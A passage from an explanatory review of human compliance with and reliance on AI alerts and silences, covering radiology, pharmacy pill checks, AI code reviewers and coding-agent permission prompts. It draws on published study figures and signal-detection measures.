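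Some radiologists used the AI software to read only the examinations it had tagged normal, then switched to their old software for the rest, including those for which the AI might have displayed a warning. They did this partly for convenience, because the AI software at first lacked a zoom function, which helps with suspicious images. An observer who saw only their choices might have concluded that they trusted the AI's all-clear but not its warnings.

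This habit also put more of the suspicious examinations in the group without AI. After adjusting for this statistically, the team estimated that radiologists with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. The 204 cancers found after warnings were 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the warnings could account for most of the increase.

### False marks and wrong suggestions

PRAIM's warnings came after the radiologist's decision. Experiments that present the AI's opinion first show how strongly a wrong opinion can influence less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI marks. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had marked something harmless.

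| Readers | Without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

Each percentage comes from only 30 readings. The pattern is still informative because all three groups performed similarly without the AI. The inexperienced readers could judge these scans about as well as the experts, but they abandoned their own judgement more readily.

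Wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a suggested rating. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Because the suggestions were ratings instead of alerts, these figures measure advice-following and do not separate compliance from reliance.

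*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) also found that wrong advice did more harm to beginners. Trainee radiologists chose the right next step for the patient in 84% of cases when a language model's estimate of cancer risk was correct, and in 67% when it was deliberately wrong. Performance declined significantly among trainees early in their residency but stayed stable among advanced trainees.

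Readers may accept an AI's errors less readily than a colleague's. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), either an AI or a person gave the first opinion on a mammogram, and a human reader gave the second. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Second readers also dismissed a few of the AI's correct alerts. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%), because it gave more false alarms than human first readers did.

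AI feedback can improve people's overall diagnostic accuracy while making them worse at detecting disease. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiography students judged X-rays before and after seeing an AI's decision and a map of the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points overall but fell by 3.4 points on examinations that showed disease. It rose by 13 points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points when it was wrong.

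### Pharmacists checking prescriptions

In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists checked whether the pills in a bottle matched the prescription. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with an AI that recommended accepting or rejecting the bottle. For half the pharmacists, the AI also displayed a chart of its level of certainty. The study recorded the pharmacists' decisions after correct and incorrect recommendations of both kinds.

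Here the signal is a wrongly filled bottle, an alert is a recommendation to reject, and an all-clear is a recommendation to accept. In the 100 trials with AI, 24 bottles were wrongly filled. The AI correctly flagged 22 of them, missed two and raised 16 false alarms, for a PPV of 58% and an NPV of 97%. The table shows how often pharmacists made the right decision.

| AI's output | No AI | AI without chart | AI with chart |
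|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alert | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Miss | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| False alarm | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Correct all-clear | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| All trials | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

The figures without AI are averages across all wrong bottles and all correct bottles. The totals differ by less than three points, but false alarms led pharmacists without the chart to reject 19% of correct bottles, compared with 5% when they worked without AI. The totals are slightly better for the AI without the chart, but pharmacists caught 95% of all wrong bottles with the chart and 91% without it.

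These rates are enough to estimate compliance and reliance, each measured as a shift in the criterion from the unaided baseline. The ideal values below are for a person whose unaided d′ is about 2.5, the same as the pharmacists'.

| | Compliance | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| AI without chart | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| AI with chart | 0.70 | −0.06 |
| Ideal | 0.59 | 0.90 |

Pharmacists without the chart complied with the alerts about as much as they should have. Their errors after false alarms do not show excess compliance, because a person who makes good use of alerts that are right 58% of the time will accept some false ones. These pharmacists relied on the all-clear too little, and those with the chart did not rely on it at all.

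Lester and colleagues think the chart made pharmacists more cautious by reminding them that the AI could be wrong, and they conclude that it protected against the AI's misses. The evidence for that protection is weak because each pharmacist saw only two misses. The 76.7% and 83.3% in the table are 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30. The evidence that the chart reduced reliance is stronger, since it comes mainly from 900 correct all-clears in each group. But the team compared both groups with the same combined baseline, so the pharmacists with the chart may have been more cautious to begin with. The bottles also differed between the trials with and without AI.

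Pharmacists took longest to decide after false alarms, averaging 9.3 seconds without the chart and 7.6 with it. After a correct all-clear, they took about five seconds. They might respond differently to alerts in real pharmacies, which fill only about 1.5% of prescriptions wrongly. At that error rate, 6% of the experimental AI's alerts would be correct. The original AI identified 98.5% of pills correctly, but the team made it less accurate for the experiment so that pharmacists would see enough of its errors.

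Trust again did not match behaviour. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) analysed trust ratings from the same experiment. Pharmacists who saw the chart trusted the AI more by the end, although they relied less on its all-clear.

Misses reduced trust more than false alarms did, contrary to several of the laboratory experiments described earlier. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because a false alarm leads to a second check, but a patient can receive the wrong drug after a miss. The difference was clear only in the group with the chart. Pharmacists in that group saw the AI approve a wrong bottle while displaying high certainty, which may have made the error seem worse.

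In a later experiment, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026, *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust*) had 50 pharmacists use two versions of an AI. One showed its advice from the start, and the other gave its opinion only when it disagreed with the pharmacist's decision, much like the warnings in PRAIM. When the AI wrongly objected to a correct bottle, trust fell by about two points more on a 100-point scale if the objection came after the decision than if the advice was shown from the start. The difference is small for one false alarm, but every false alarm in the second version contradicts a pharmacist who was already right.

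## AI assistants and agents that flag problems or ask for approval

Software built on language models fits the alarm framework when its users can say what event it looks for and can infer something about that event from its silence. Two common kinds, AI code reviewers and coding agents, nearly fit. An AI code reviewer reads a *pull request*, a set of changes a programmer proposes to a shared program, and comments on some lines but not others. A coding agent runs commands on the user's computer and asks permission for some of them.

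| | AI code reviewer | Agent that asks permission |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A block of changed code | An action the agent is about to take |
| Signal | The block contains a defect | The user would not want the action if they understood it |
| Alert | A comment | A permission prompt |
| Silence | No comment | The agent acts without asking |
| Compliance | Checking or changing the code because of the comment | Examining or denying the action because of the prompt |
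| Reliance | Leaving uncommented code unread | Not checking what the agent did unasked |
| Base rate | Share of blocks with a defect | Share of actions that are unwanted |
| Operator's own evidence | The code, its tests and knowledge of the project | The text of the command and knowledge of the task |

### Comments on code

The number of silences depends on what counts as one case. If an AI reviewer comments on three of the 50 functions changed in a pull request, counting by function gives 47 silences, while counting by pull request gives one alert and no silences. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* counts whole reviews, and reports that Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer, comments in 71% of them and is silent in the other 29%. GitHub defends this restraint by saying "Silence is better than noise", which amounts to choosing a strict threshold for commenting. The base rate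 of defects is usually unknown, because nobody finds every defect in real code.

Developers often have evidence that the AI lacks. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 32% of developers reported that AI feedback can be wrong because the AI doesn't know unwritten facts about the project. For *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues read 470 discussions of AI comments that remained unresolved. In 112 of them, developers explained that the code was that way on purpose, and in 67 they said the suggestion was wrong.

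Acceptance rates vary greatly with the definition of acceptance. Cynthia and colleagues counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its thread as resolved. Among 54,713 comments in 341 projects, the resolution rates were 72.9% for Copilot, 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for Codex. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead classified developers' replies to another AI reviewer, CodeRabbit. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%.

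These results do not show that CodeRabbit is half as good as Copilot. Only 31,073 of its 332,693 comments received a reply, and developers explicitly accepted 3.4% of all comments and explicitly rejected 5.3%. They may have fixed many of the other problems without replying, or ignored them. A resolved thread is also weak evidence that a developer accepted the comment, because developers can close a thread without changing anything. In 114 of the 470 unresolved discussions, developers had accepted the comment but not closed the thread.

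An experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) covers code that the AI reviewer did not comment on, which the figures above do not. The researchers planted 48 defects and other quality problems in small programs and asked 29 developers to review some of the programs, with or without a review by GPT-4. The developers kept 89% of the issues that GPT-4 raised. Its reviews included 42% of the planted problems on average, but developers who started from them found a median of 50%, the same as those working alone.

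The aided developers would have found about 71% of the planted problems if they had kept every one that GPT-4 flagged and found half of the rest. They may have fallen short of that figure because they searched unflagged code less. Their comments clustered on the lines GPT-4 had mentioned and covered 371 distinct lines, compared with 484 for unaided developers. They did not finish sooner, so checking GPT-4's comments probably took time they could have spent searching.

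But the same totals could occur without any reliance. If GPT-4 flagged only problems that developers would have found anyway, its comments would add nothing and the remaining problems would be the hard ones. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare aided and unaided developers on the problems that the AI missed, as Alberdi and colleagues did with mammograms. GPT-4 is also far weaker than current models, so its 42% is weak evidence of how today's AI reviewers perform, though how developers divide their attention may have changed less.

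Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have written their own. This would keep the AI's review from influencing their first search for problems, unless they search less carefully because they expect help later.

### Permission prompts

Acceptance rates for comments and approval rates for prompts measure opposite responses to an alert. A developer who accepts a comment treats the alert as correct, but a user who approves a command treats the prompt as a false alarm. A very high approval rate therefore means that users rarely treat a prompt as a real warning and deny the command.

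According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), the company's coding agent by default asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Because such a prompt appears before dangerous and safe commands alike, its hit rate and false alarm rate are both 100%. It gives the user a chance to look at each command, but it should not shift an ideal user's criterion.

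When an agent asks for approval, the user may have little information about what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that prompts show commands but not their effects on files. For instance, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that script contains.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone does not show that users are careless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are for dangerous commands and users would want all the others to run. A user who made no mistakes would approve 99%. One user reads every prompt and denies nine of the dangerous commands, along with 21 harmless ones by mistake. Another denies 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the first stops nine dangerous commands and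 the second stops 0.3 on average.

The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. This suggests they do not approve everything by reflex, but it does not prove that they read plans more carefully than commands, because plans may need changing more often.

A better test of whether people read approval prompts is to plant one whose right answer is known. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with an AI agent and replaced the text of one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. If everyone who read the prompt recognised the danger, about one in seven read it. The share who blocked the command fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

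The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check. Still, the decline fits *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

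### Asking less often

If prompts appeared only before suspicious actions, each would be more informative, and users would probably deny more of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) partly tests this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks they had assigned, and seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

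One group had to approve every action. They blocked 59.6% of the unauthorised actions and let 94.1% of the necessary ones run, a d′ of about 1.8. A second group was asked about only ten actions, which a language model had chosen and which included all seven unauthorised ones. This raised the PPV of a prompt from 39% to 70%, but the second group blocked only 53.9% of the unauthorised actions. By the contingent criterion formulas, a group with the same d′ as the first would have blocked about 83% if it had fully adjusted to the selective prompts. The session may have been too short for participants to notice how selective the prompts were.

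A third group set their own rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then approved 67% of the unauthorised actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action. The comparison is imperfect because "never" rules had already removed some actions, and Yan put some late recruits in this group without randomising them.

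Not all of these approvals were mistakes from the user's point of view. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip. Yan therefore separates what the task authorised from what people wanted. A researcher has to choose which of the two to treat as the signal before calling an approval an error.

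### Translating the usual measures

Most research on AI advice measures whether people follow it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people follow AI advice appropriately. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, in which following wrong advice is "overreliance" and rejecting correct advice is "underreliance". For a yes-or-no aid, overreliance includes both accepting a false alarm and accepting a miss, which are different errors.

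Suppose an AI code reviewer is wrong about 50 blocks of code, with 40 false alarms and 10 misses. One developer accepts 20 of the false alarms but catches every miss. Another accepts 10 false alarms and all 10 misses. Both accept 20 of the 50 wrong judgments, so both have an overreliance rate of 40%. The first developer makes 20 needless changes and needs help judging the reviewer's comments. The second makes only 10 needless changes but also lets 10 defects through, and needs to read the code that the reviewer didn't comment on.

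The traditional view also counts errors that people would have made anyway as overreliance. This happens, for example, when a developer overlooks a defect and the AI then misses it too, even though the AI changed nothing. Another ten studies avoided this by using the two ratios described earlier, which start from the judgement people made before they saw the advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, call them *relative AI reliance* (how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the AI was right) and *relative self-reliance* (how often they kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong).

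Each ratio covers both alerts and silence. With two possible answers, the direction of the disagreement shows which response is involved:

| First judgement | AI's output | Truth | If the person switches | Ratio affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defect | Alert | Defect | Complies with a correct alert | AI reliance rises |
| Defect | Silence | No defect | Relies on a correct silence | AI reliance rises |
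| No defect | Alert | No defect | Complies with a false alarm | Self-reliance falls |
| Defect | Silence | Defect | Relies on a miss | Self-reliance falls |

Researchers who already have such data can calculate compliance and reliance by reporting the four rows separately. But the two-step procedure, which 20 of the 22 studies used at least once, cannot detect someone who searches less because the AI is silent, since people finish searching before they see the AI's output. To measure reduced searching, an experiment must also include people who see the AI's output from the start and people who never see it.

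### Following advice too often, or in the wrong cases

Even measuring how often someone follows alerts and how often they rely on silence does not show why they use advice badly. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish following the AI too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. They consider only cases where the person's judgement differs from the AI's, and compare the person with a rational decision-maker who has the same information.

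Suppose a developer and an AI disagree about 100 blocks of code. Sixty disagreements concern the rules of the programming language, where the AI is right 90% of the time. The other 40 concern the purpose of the code, where it is right 20% of the time. The developer does best by following the AI on the first 60 and overruling it on the other 40, which gives 54 + 32 = 86 correct decisions.

One developer follows the AI in 60 cases chosen at random. That is exactly as often as she should, but she makes only about 52 correct decisions. Guo and colleagues call her shortfall *discrimination loss*. Telling her to trust the AI less would not help, because she already follows it the right number of times. Another developer follows the AI in 80 cases, including all 60 about the language, and makes 74 correct decisions. His shortfall is *reliance loss*, because he follows the AI in the 60 cases where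 he should but also in 20 where he shouldn't.

The distinction changed the interpretation of an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's explanations had not helped, and Bansal's team suspected that they made people follow the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow it too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from poor choices about which advice to accept. Guo's team suggests designing explanations to show when the AI is likely to be right, instead of trying to raise or lower trust overall.

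The measure still combines responses to alerts and to silence, but researchers could calculate both losses separately for each. With an AI code reviewer, discrimination loss would mean that developers accept the wrong comments after alerts and recheck the wrong code after silence.

### When silence means that nothing was checked

A green light from a factory inspector's aid means that the aid measured the item, but silence from a language model or agent can mean several things. An AI code reviewer that makes no comment may have found nothing, withheld a doubtful comment, or lacked a file it needed. In Yan's third group, an action could run without a request for approval because the user had allowed that type of action or because none of the four rules covered it.

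Users also turn off approval requests themselves. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. When such a rule applies, the agent's silence results from the user's earlier decision and gives no information about whether the command is safe.

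An AI's silence can mean "checked, nothing found" or "not checked", and a negative predictive value (NPV) that combines the two is misleading. Suppose 20 of 1,000 blocks of code contain a defect, and an AI examines a random half of the blocks. It catches 80% of the defects there and gives false alarms on 10% of the sound blocks. About one in 220 of the blocks it examined without comment has a defect, compared with one in 50 of those it skipped. The average for all silent blocks is about one in 79, which is wrong for both groups. The AI should report the two results separately, so that operators can rely on the first and examine the skipped blocks themselves.

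Even a real check may be useless for some kinds of defect. In small experiments with planted bugs, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of the bugs, depending on the model and how much specialist knowledge the bugs required. Teams would therefore need to estimate a separate NPV for each broad kind of defect, which they could do by planting known examples.

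### Free text and several options

A comment can correctly locate a problem but misidentify it. In one of the planted-bug experiments, a function used the wrong interpolation method. In all five runs, the AI instead objected to an assumption about sorting and declared the implementation correct, so each comment was both a false alarm and a miss. A developer can also accept that a problem exists but reject the proposed fix.

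Researchers can keep the framework by asking separately whether the developer accepted that something was wrong, identified the right problem, and repaired it. Only the first is a response to an alert in the usual sense. For advice with several fixed options, such as an exam question, Guo and colleagues' method works unchanged because it only measures whether the person chose the AI's answer when it differed from their own.

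Checking whether a flagged problem was fixed takes longer than counting closed review threads. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a reviewer who notices that a program accepts a quantity of −3, although it should accept only positive quantities. The first fix rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. A later version rejects both, but then a change elsewhere makes the program accept zero again, and the review thread could stay closed the whole time.

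Alenezi proposes turning each comment into tests and rerunning them whenever the relevant code changes. In artificial histories of small programs, a rule that treated a comment as resolved once its line had changed was wrong in 73% of the states where the problem remained. Tests written from the comments alone reduced this to 13%.

Some agents' permission prompts let users deny an action, approve it once, or approve it for a whole session. Approving it for the session responds to one alert but also silences later ones, so researchers should record it separately from a single approval.

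### Persuasive explanations and shared errors

Unlike a warning light, a language model can explain its alarms, and the explanation can make a false alarm sound convincing. Casolin and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation with 274 people and found no benefit over advice without explanations. Explanations that included similar examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand, but people who saw them accepted more wrong advice.

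*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only when they help people verify an AI's answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the path, a person can quickly check the answer by following the path. But highlighting the words that influenced an AI's judgement of a hotel review does not show whether the judgement is right. When an AI reports a defect in code, a test that fails because of the defect lets a person check the report, as the path does for the maze.

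This remedy works better for alerts than for silence, because a single test can prove that a defect exists but not that there are none. Developers can therefore learn to reject false alarms more easily than to catch misses.

When a model explains its own judgement, people can count the same evidence twice, because the explanation and the judgement come from the same source. The problem is worse when a user knows about an action only from the agent's description. A list of the files that would change, produced by a separate program, would give the user evidence that depends less on the agent's account.

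When errors are correlated for other reasons, researchers can use a method that doesn't assume independence. Guo and colleagues calculate their benchmark from the observed combinations of the person's judgement, the AI's advice and the truth, so it already includes any overlap. The method requires many cases with known answers. With complex material such as text, almost every case is unique, so they group similar cases to avoid mistaking chance patterns for useful information.

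### Aids that change between versions

Operators learn an aid's predictive values from experience, but a software update can change them suddenly. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check the default for many Claude Code users. Previously, if the agent acted without asking, the action was of a type that needed no approval or a user's rule allowed it. Under the new default, the agent's silence usually means that a classifier has judged the action acceptable. Users who had learned when to check the agent's work under the old system had to learn again.

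Long studies are hard to interpret because both the tool and its users can change. Lin and colleagues found that developers accepted a growing share of CodeRabbit's comments between September 2023 and September 2025, which they attribute to improvements in the tool. Developers might also have become more willing to accept its comments, or learned to configure it better.

The best remedy is to test every new version on the same set of cases with known answers and tell users when the error rates change. Misses are so rare in ordinary use that the next version might arrive before a team had found enough of them to estimate those rates. Researchers should also record which version each person used and analyse the versions separately.
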